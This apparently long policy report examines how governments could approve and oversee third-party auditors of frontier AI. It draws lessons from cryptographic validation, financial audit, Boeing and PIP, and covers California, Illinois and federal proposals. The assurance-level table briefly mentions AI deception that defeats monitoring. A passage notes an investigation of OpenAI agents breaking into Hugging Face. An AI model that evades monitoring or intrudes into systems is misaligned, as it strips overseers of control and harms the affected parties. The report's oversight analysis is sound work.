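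The CMVP has had both problems. Celi and colleagues write that testing and validation could take up to two years, which they blame on understaffing, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documentation. Hawes said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months by January 2026. The improvement came "in spite of" staff losses at NIST, which had lost more than 700 positions in a year, including about 89 in the laboratory that houses the programme.

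The public list has since become shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 244 entries on 24 July 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 on 30 November. The programme handled 262 products in fiscal year 2025, or about 22 a month (O'Reilly and Rigopoulos, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report for NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Program*). At that rate, the July list would take about eleven months to clear and the November list about eight. Part of the fall could come from companies withdrawing modules or submitting fewer, so it does not prove that reviews became faster.

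The November list also shows that the queue for review had become short, though much of the work remained. Of the 172 entries that NIST displayed, only 13 were waiting for review. Staff were reviewing 69 and checking the laboratories' answers on another 19, while 65 were back with the laboratories for corrections. The other six were at the payment or final stage.

### What NIST has tried

In 2024 the programme offered companies interim certificates. These lasted two years instead of the usual five because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by atsec, another testing laboratory. The laboratory reported that the queue was "much improved" by the end of that year. Lawlor wrote a year later that the measure had not significantly shortened waiting times. Both accounts could be right if the interim certificates cleared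 many old reports while new ones kept arriving. The Amazon module joined the queue after the offer had closed and still waited 329 days.

NIST has also limited incoming work by pausing applications from new laboratories. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) attributes the pause to a lack of CMVP resources to assess applicants in time, extends it to any application received since January 2025, and sets no date for reopening. A shortage of government reviewers can therefore limit the number of private testers as well as delay their reports. Admitting more laboratories would probably have lengthened the queue, because they would have sent more reports to the same reviewers.

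Fees give laboratories a reason to submit better work. Under the 2018 price list in NIST's *Archived Notices*, a new module cost $8,000 or $10,000 to review, depending on its security level. NIST charged a further $3,000 or $4,000 if the report needed extra time because it was complex or of poor quality. But a report cannot move forward until NIST has processed the payment. Lawlor reported that during the October 2025 government shutdown, reviewers counted as essential staff but the administrators who handled fees did not.

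The most ambitious reform is automation. Reviewers used to work through hundreds of pages, often in unsearchable files. Under the new system, which NIST has been introducing during 2026, a laboratory first registers the module's features, and a server returns a list of the requirements for that type of module. The laboratory then submits its evidence for each requirement in a fixed format, and the server immediately flags any gaps, before a person reads the submission.

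Celi and colleagues expect that the process will still need people, for example to notice when a laboratory has submitted a network switch as a software module. The new system so far covers only first submissions. A company that changes a validated module to fix a newly discovered flaw has to use a different route, which the project has left for later. That gap would matter more in AI, where developers often change their models.

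### Three fields where government reads less

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) is unusual because government staff review every report. In financial audit, aviation and medical devices, public authorities have relied more on checking the testers.

| Field | Who does the checking | What government sees | Failure that exposed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic modules | Accredited laboratory, paid by the maker | Every report | Waits of up to two years |
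| US financial audit | Registered audit firm, paid by the company | The published opinion, and the working papers of selected audits | Enron; leaked inspection plans at KPMG |
| US aircraft certification | The manufacturer's own employees, acting for the regulator | The parts of the work that it keeps for itself | Boeing 737 MAX |
| EU medical devices | Approved private body, paid by the maker | Mainly the private body's competence | PIP breast implants |

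### Financial audit

A US public company hires an audit firm to give an opinion on its accounts, and investors receive the opinion with the company's annual report. Congress created a regulator for these firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore risked losing more than its audit fee if it upset Enron. The 2002 law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but the companies still pay for the audits.

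The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the audit team. They record the most serious type of deficiency when the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB reported such deficiencies in 29% of the audits it inspected in 2020, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

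Those rates probably overstate how often auditors fall short, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. A deficiency also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. But even the lowest of these rates is high for an industry with settled standards and two decades of inspections. A public body that accepted private AI auditors' conclusions without examining the evidence behind them would have little reason to expect better audits.

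Confidential inspection plans are valuable to the firms being inspected, which may try to obtain them. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. Some of the information came through a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. KPMG staff then went back over some of the listed audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Staff are likely to move between the regulator and the regulated firms in AI too, because so few people have the necessary skills.

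Inspections usually come too late to stop a fraud in progress. For urgent cases, Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It requires an auditor that comes across signs of an illegal act to raise the alarm in stages:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably occurred. If so, it tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
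2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, senior management has not taken proper action, and that failure is likely to make the auditor qualify its opinion or resign.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within one more business day. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

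The auditor is also protected from private lawsuits over what it says in that report. Similar protection would solve a problem in AI testing, where an evaluator bound by a confidentiality contract may have no safe way to tell the government about a danger. Section 10A gives the company a chance to report first, but the company can't stop the auditor's report by doing nothing.

Auditors have rarely used the procedure. The Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that the SEC had received about 30 Section 10A reports in more than seven years. Boards may usually act before the last stage, or auditors may avoid reaching a conclusion that would force them to report a paying client. The low number of reports could fit either explanation.

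A similar duty for AI evaluators would need a different trigger, because Section 10A depends on an illegal act, and a model that can help someone attack a power grid may be legal. The rule would have to specify which dangerous findings start the reporting period, and evaluators would have to be able to recognise them without a long argument about test methods.

### Boeing and delegated certification

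The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers to make findings on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were part of this system, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. These employees knew the aircraft far better than outsiders could, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

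The FAA delegated more of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at the start to 79 of 91 by the end. The aircraft entered service in 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

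Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not. Information can thus reach a public body without reaching the people who need it. An AI receiving body would have the same problem if, for example, its cyber specialists saw a troubling result but the staff responsible for referrals saw only a summary.

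The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. For example, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

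A survey Boeing conducted in 2016 helps explain this silence. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibits companies from interfering with their work.

Delegation failed because the insiders who did the checking could not safely pass on bad news, and the FAA had too few people who understood the system well enough to ask for it. Relying on insiders was not the whole problem, as the FAA needed their knowledge and manufacturers had certified many safe aircraft this way. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view from cases in consumer products and energy. They favour drawing on industry's expertise while keeping strong ways to verify its safety claims independently.

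The Boeing case is relevant to proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike Boeing's delegates, these evaluators would not be employed by the company they evaluate, which removes the most direct form of pressure. But the developer would still control their access, so they would need a way to contact the receiving body without the developer's approval, and someone there with the technical knowledge to understand them.

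### Medical devices and the PIP implants

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify riskier medical devices. A national authority checks each body's competence and can withdraw its status. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which issues the certificate. Government staff do not normally review each file, so this system can handle far more products than the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) with the same number of officials.

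The best-known failure of EU medical device certification involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the company's quality system. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and concealed this from the auditors. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. Purchase records would have been an obvious place to look for the industrial silicone.

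Private auditors missed the fraud for years. The French medicines regulator discovered it in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act when they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. So many years after the fraud came to light, the courts were still deciding what a careful auditor should have done.

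The EU's current regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. It also made them all reapply for approval under stricter conditions. The stricter rules were a reasonable response to PIP, but they gave notified bodies more work while reducing their number. Only about 20 had approval when the regulation began to apply, fewer than half as many as under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate took 13 to 18 months on average. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines, partly to prevent shortages of devices.

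An AI developer could make a substitution like PIP's by giving an evaluator one version of a model and selling another, or by adding safeguards before a test and weakening them afterwards. An evaluator can check for this by buying ordinary access under another name and repeating some of the questions. This works less well for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't buy access to them.

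### What carries over to AI

Cryptographic testing depends on knowing what a correct result is. For the algorithms inside a module, NIST can supply test inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, so a computer can do most of the checking. O'Reilly and Rigopoulos report 1,598 validated algorithm implementations in fiscal 2025, about six times the number of whole modules. Reviewing a module takes more human judgement, but reviewers still have a fixed list of requirements, and Lawlor warns companies that partial compliance is never enough.

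No such answer key exists for a model's ability to help build a weapon, so a government certificate that a model had passed would suggest more certainty than the tests can provide. A public body can still copy the CMVP's automated checks for completeness. A server could send back any report that omits the model version, the time limit or the results for each task, even while experts disagree about which test is best. The EU's experience suggests that a government that demands a high standard before enough testers can meet it may have to postpone its own deadlines.

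The small number of frontier developers would limit the number of reports to review. If six developers each released four major models a year and an evaluator filed one report on each model, a receiving body would get 24 reports a year, compared with the CMVP's 262 products. Unlike the PCAOB, it would not need to rely on samples. It would still need a sizeable staff. If a full check, including repeated tests, takes two specialists three months, 24 reports would require 12 specialists working all year.

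However, having so few developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An audit firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but an AI auditor with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and audit work. Surprise inspections would also be harder, because every frontier AI developer would expect to be inspected, whereas the PCAOB can hide which of thousands of audits it will inspect. A receiving body could instead keep secret which tests it will repeat or which claims it will check.

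Speed is the biggest difference. The CMVP's ordinary certificates last five years, so a year's wait is costly but the result is still useful. If an AI developer releases a new model every three months and a report takes as long as Amazon's did, four newer models will be out before the review ends. Delay also harms different people. A company waiting for a cryptographic certificate cannot sell the module to federal agencies as validated, so it has good reason to press for faster reviews. An AI developer that only has to file a report can keep selling its model while the report awaits review, and the public bears the risk.

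Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the pace of an audit to how quickly its subject changes. They would combine periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, with automated monitoring of what changes fastest and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. A receiving body could organise its own work similarly. A review lasting months, like the CMVP's, may be acceptable for a report on how a company protects its model weights, but a finding that a newly released model can carry out a serious attack needs a specialist's attention within days. The body would therefore need to keep some staff free of the ordinary queue.

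## How do governments decide which testers to trust?

Governments have four main ways to approve testers. They can keep a public register, rely on accreditation to a standard, issue licences, or accept work signed by individually certified professionals. Some fields combine these methods. In US financial audit, a firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and the accountants who sign its work hold state licences.

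| Route | Who judges competence | What independence means | How approval ends | What it adds to a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Mostly the tester, which describes its own qualifications | Rules in law, which an agency checks after a complaint | The agency removes the entry | A known author who answers to an agency; little about quality |
| Accreditation to a standard | Assessors who know that kind of test | Impartiality, which assessors check in the tester's structure and records | The accreditor suspends or withdraws recognition | Good evidence for the named kinds of test, none for others |
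| State licence | A state agency or its examiners | Conditions of the licence, which can cover ownership, fees and other clients | The agency revokes the licence and the tester must stop work | As much as the entry test is worth |
| Certification of individuals | A professional body, through exams and experience | Personal duties, such as owning no shares in the client | The body strikes the person off | Evidence about the judgement of whoever signed; little about the firm's tools or access |

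Whether a tester is approved matters most when its report is reassuring. If a tester finds that a model can carry out an attack, the receiving body can ask for the transcript and try to repeat the attack, regardless of who the tester was. If the tester finds nothing, the body's staff have to judge how thoroughly the tester looked.

Suppose one new model in five has a certain dangerous ability. A competent tester finds it 90% of the time, a weak tester finds it 40% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If half the registered testers are competent, a model with a clean report still has an 8% chance of being dangerous. If accreditation raises the competent share to 90%, that chance falls to just under 4%. Even competent testers sometimes miss the ability, so a government body that wants more certainty needs a second test.

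### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two of these routes. SB 813 creates a voluntary state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency runs both. Both laws use the term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

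| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | The agency, and auditors that choose to seek designation | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Main date | Agency rules due by 1 January 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029; unregistered audits banned from that day |
| Entry test | Criteria that the agency has yet to write | None beyond filing the required information |
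| Payment by the developer | Allowed at market rates, if not tied to the result | Allowed if reasonable |
| What the state receives | A yearly report on the IVO's methods, funding and governance | Information about the auditor, and complaints |
| Duty on developers to hire an auditor | None | None |

SB 813 leaves most of the details to the agency. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods, according to the final text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that account for factors including false statements, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Working groups will advise on all this, and the law requires them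 to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies that IVOs will assess can influence who qualifies.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) described the bill as a plan to certify verifiers by 2028. The final text sets that deadline only for the rules, so the first designation could come later. It also omits two provisions from earlier drafts. The March 2025 draft would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), and the January 2026 draft would have created a state AI safety commission. Under the final law, an audit in a lawsuit over harm is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

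AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they can do the work, so its registry works in law as a licence with almost no entry test. Under the final terms, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must list any accreditations, describe their services in up to 500 words and file an operating procedure naming the standards they use. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

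The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not review its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a material role at the client in the matter under audit. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier draft would have barred such jobs for a year after the audit ended. The final law dropped that restriction, so an individual can join the client right after signing a favourable report, provided that nobody discussed the job beforehand.

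Licensed accountants can satisfy these independence and competence rules by following their profession's standards. If one breaks the AI law, the state's accountancy board investigates. For other auditors, the agency may investigate a complaint, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

Registration could be expensive if few auditors register. The agency may charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft of the bill. If fees had to cover all of it and only 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which a specialist non-profit could not easily afford. The final scheme may cost less, and the legislature can fund part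 of it.

Business groups opposed the laws, while OpenAI supported both. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that a registry without clear standards would breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance objected to a California regime while national and international standards were still developing.

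The Chamber's point still applies to the final text, since the register will list good and bad auditors together until someone writes a standard. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts whether the state should set one. The group was due to report in November, according to Johnson (2026), *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The register will at least let the agency trace and remove a dishonest auditor, which it cannot do today.

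Neither law requires testers to send the state their findings about a model. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client, and under SB 813, an IVO's yearly report covers the IVO itself. California will therefore learn a lot about its testers but very little about what they found, unless another law or an investigation brings in the reports.

### Virginia, Congress and the United Kingdom

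Virginia enacted HB 797 and its Senate companion, which directed the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs was feasible. Under Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, the study must cover the risks of AI used in the state, whether anyone can measure them, and the cost of a scheme. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider licensing IVOs and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency could run the licences. The report was due on 1 November 2026.

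In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published a few days before that deadline, Transparency Coalition forecast a licensing bill in early 2027. The group advocates for such laws, and the Act allows the commission to recommend against them. Virginia currently has no licence for AI auditors.

The VET AI Act, a federal bill that Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito have reintroduced, would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI systems and to study the market for it. It would also set up an advisory committee to recommend criteria for certifying the people or organisations that do the work, according to Capito's office. NIST would write the guidelines but would not assess auditors itself. Congress has not passed the bill, and the senators will have to introduce it again if it does not pass before the session ends in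 early January 2027. The draft Great American AI Act would go further and have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre license IVOs.

The UK government prefers to start by certifying or registering individual professionals. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, which compared this approach with certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. The department judged the first approach the most promising because the other two depend more heavily on technical standards that are still immature. The government planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and set aside £11 million for an innovation fund. The roadmap is a policy document without legal force, and no working certification scheme is known to have followed by December 2026.

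Certifying individual auditors first makes sense when methods change faster than standards bodies can write them down, since a well-trained auditor can adapt. But even an excellent auditor with three weeks of ordinary customer access will miss what the developer doesn't show customers. Certification also lets the receiving body hold someone responsible for a careless report, but this works only if the professional body is willing to revoke it.

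### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Both California laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 bans tying payment to the result, which stops a developer from directly buying a good report, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year.

A government body that receives audit reports can give auditors a financial reason to be careful by repeating some of their tests, even if it can impose only small penalties. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. If a damning report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. A lenient report costs nothing unless someone finds out. For honesty to pay better, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million if the chance of discovery is 5%, but only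 $3 million if the chance is 50%. Most auditors also care about their reputation and the truth, so they will behave better than they would if they cared only about money.

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access face the same problem even when they aren't paid. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. In-kind help makes an evaluator's independence even harder to judge. Stan reported that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry also relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. None of this is evidence that METR softened its findings, but an evaluator without the credits would have needed another source for the $400,000.

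Auditors have commercial reasons to want rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House's accord with AI companies, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the same accord. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The argument about undercutting is still sound, because a client that needs only a signed report has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

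The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

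Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. All the changes were introduced together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. Repeat tests are also much easier to arrange for a chimney than for a closed AI model.

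Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators with a pool of money, large business customers and an industry levy as other possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because the evidence is thin. They think insurers deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. That reasoning is weaker for catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed the policy limit. Under Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an independent non-profit would run a pooled fund and decide which assessors qualify, based on their record of finding weaknesses by attacking models and on their own security.

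### The clearinghouse proposal

The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would handle approval, payment and selection. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, with direct government oversight of the firms. Developers could choose whether to join, and part of their fees would help new auditors enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign every audit, so an auditor would not lose a client for writing a harsh report.

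The cost looks manageable for companies that train frontier models, though a small start-up could not afford it. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit of one system, and $1 million or more for a deeper audit that also looks at the company. If six developers each released four major models a year, one basic audit per model and one deeper audit per company would cost $13 million to $20 million a year. If the clearinghouse cost as much to run as California's estimate for its auditor scheme, the total would be $18 million to $30 million, or $3 million to $5 million per developer.

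The opt-in design is a bigger weakness than the cost. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out and hire a more lenient auditor. Members would need a benefit that outsiders lack, and government contracts are the obvious one. Brundage and colleagues separately recommend including audit requirements in public procurement, which would fit the clearinghouse well.

Either developers or the government could capture the clearinghouse. Developers could threaten to leave and withdraw their fees if it assigned auditors they disliked, though a compulsory levy would remove that threat. Political pressure is harder to prevent, and it is the Federation's own reason for wanting a new body. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House that can do this could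 also try to influence which auditor a clearinghouse sends to a favoured company. Capturing the clearinghouse would affect every audit it assigned, whereas capturing one auditor in a private market affects only that auditor's clients.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove the board members of the oversight body they propose, and that people from outside the AI and audit industries hold a significant share of the seats. An international board would be harder for one administration to control, but also harder to set up, because American developers hold secrets that the US government may not want foreign appointees to see.

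Experts are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. More than 100 of them were technical staff at UK AISI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

If each of the 24 basic audits takes four people two months, together they need the equivalent of 16 people working full-time for a year. Six company audits that each take ten people six months need another 30. The field could probably supply these 46 people. A permanent team of 25 for every developer would instead require 150 people, much of the private workforce. Brundage and colleagues similarly think broad coverage is likely achievable at the lower levels of scrutiny, but that evaluators could not immediately meet demand at the highest.

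A shortage of testers would also weaken neutral assignment. If only two firms can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, every developer knows who its tester might be, and the staff of both firms know that developers offer the best-paid jobs in their field. A rule against relying on one client would also be hard to meet. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where a client threatens its independence. An auditor that works only for six frontier developers must get at least a sixth of its income, about 17%, from one of them. Paying auditors from a common pool solves this, but they then depend on the clearinghouse for all their income and have reason not to upset the officials who run it.

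Training more people would help with all of this. Brundage and colleagues point to graduate students and academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. They propose letting people without accreditation do limited technical work on audits while they learn. They also propose letting recent employees of AI companies serve as specialist subcontractors when a long waiting period would exclude too many candidates.

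### How much an audit can establish

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was as well as whether the tester was approved, because even an excellent auditor can do a quick check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence a particular audit supports.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
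| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of a system's workings, training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
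| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

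The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are poor. The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 audits to become possible in the first half of 2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods.

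A receiving body could use the assurance level to decide how much to conclude from a report. Brundage and colleagues give a sample AAL-1 conclusion: in three weeks of access, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The body should not treat this as evidence that the system can't, since more time or better prompting might reveal the ability. The level can also help the body choose what to test itself. It makes sense to repeat a reassuring AAL-1 test of a dangerous ability before spending time on an AAL-2 report that independently reproduced the company's tests.

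Staff can check whether a report meets the standard for its label. An AAL-2 audit should confirm that the tested model is the one customers get, reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations, and include interviews with employees in several departments. If a report is labeled AAL-2 but describes three weeks of customer access, the body can treat it as AAL-1 at best. No overseer currently assigns the labels, so auditors would assign their own.

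The levels also require more independence as audits get deeper. At AAL-2, auditors should be accredited and draw their revenue from several sources. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body should receive the full report and be able to inspect the audit. An audit under an ordinary contract between a developer and its chosen auditor therefore cannot reach AAL-3, however good the auditor's access. The Federation's clearinghouse is one way to remove this obstacle.

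### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, prefers a market to a single body that assigns auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments cannot keep pace with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves. It proposes that governments set the outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license expert organisations that compete to verify that companies meet it. Companies would join to gain legal clarity, access to insurance and a signal that customers trust. Verifiers would examine the models with their own tools, which Fathom compares to crash-testing a car instead of checking the maker's paperwork.

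A market of testing firms has advantages while nobody knows the best way to test a model. Competing firms can try different methods, so one may catch problems that another misses. A developer could more easily prepare for a single assigned auditor using one official method.

Whether competition improves testing depends on what customers reward. If insurers charge less for models that passed a strict verifier, developers have a reason to choose one. If customers look only for a certificate, developers will choose whichever licensed verifier is cheapest and least troublesome. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditors, without a government-licensed corps of auditors or rules on conflicts of interest. It prefers Anthropic's framework, which includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. But under SB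 813, developers may still choose and pay their verifier. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) listed Fathom as the source of an earlier draft of that bill.

Fathom, the leading advocate of competing verifiers, thinks that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as attacks with biological weapons or loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. So even Fathom is unsure that developers should be able to choose among verifiers for the dangers that most concern a body receiving reports.

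### Getting the scope right

The Center for Democracy and Technology's warnings about badly designed schemes imply three conditions for a useful one, which a better approval system would not guarantee. Assessors must examine whatever creates the danger, cover the harms that affect people most, and work under rules that prevent a company from using the result to shield itself.

California's final laws meet the last condition best. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers immunity, which would have given them a strong reason to find a lenient certifier and left injured people with no claim. An audit that counts only as evidence in court does much less damage if it is wrong. How well the laws meet the other two conditions depends on what other statutes require, because a covered AI audit is limited to what a company needs to comply with state law. Miranda Bogen, the Center's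 chief technologist, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the laws a first step towards a system with more required audits.

The Center's example of a failed scope is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. After enforcement began, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the others had no such tool, had decided that the law did not cover theirs, or had ignored the law. Stricter approval of auditors would not have affected employers that never hired one.

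## What must a law on audit reports settle?

California's two new laws settle who may audit an AI developer, but the audit report stays with the client. A law that sends reports to government must also settle who files them, how often, what counts as urgent, what a report contains, who gets a copy, what the recipient must do and what happens when a developer ignores the rules. Two American texts cover most of these questions in detail, and they often differ.

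Illinois's SB 315 is law. It passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The other text is section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment on 4 June 2026. Congress never voted on it, and in July its sponsors turned the safety provisions into a separate bill with important changes.

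Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers report on themselves. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that duty before passing the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows SB 53's definitions and thresholds but adds the audit duty. In all three texts, the heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

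| Design choice | Illinois SB 315 (law) | Federal draft, June 2026 (not law) | California SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The developer | The auditor; the developer files a separate response | The developer, about itself |
| How often | Yearly audit from 2028 | Audit at least twice a year | No audit; a public report with each new model |
| Urgent reports | Developer: 72 hours after a critical safety incident | Auditor: 7 days if an earlier finding no longer holds. Developer: 15 days after an incident | Developer: 15 days after an incident |
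| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer complied | Whether it complied and whether its safeguards are adequate | Nothing |
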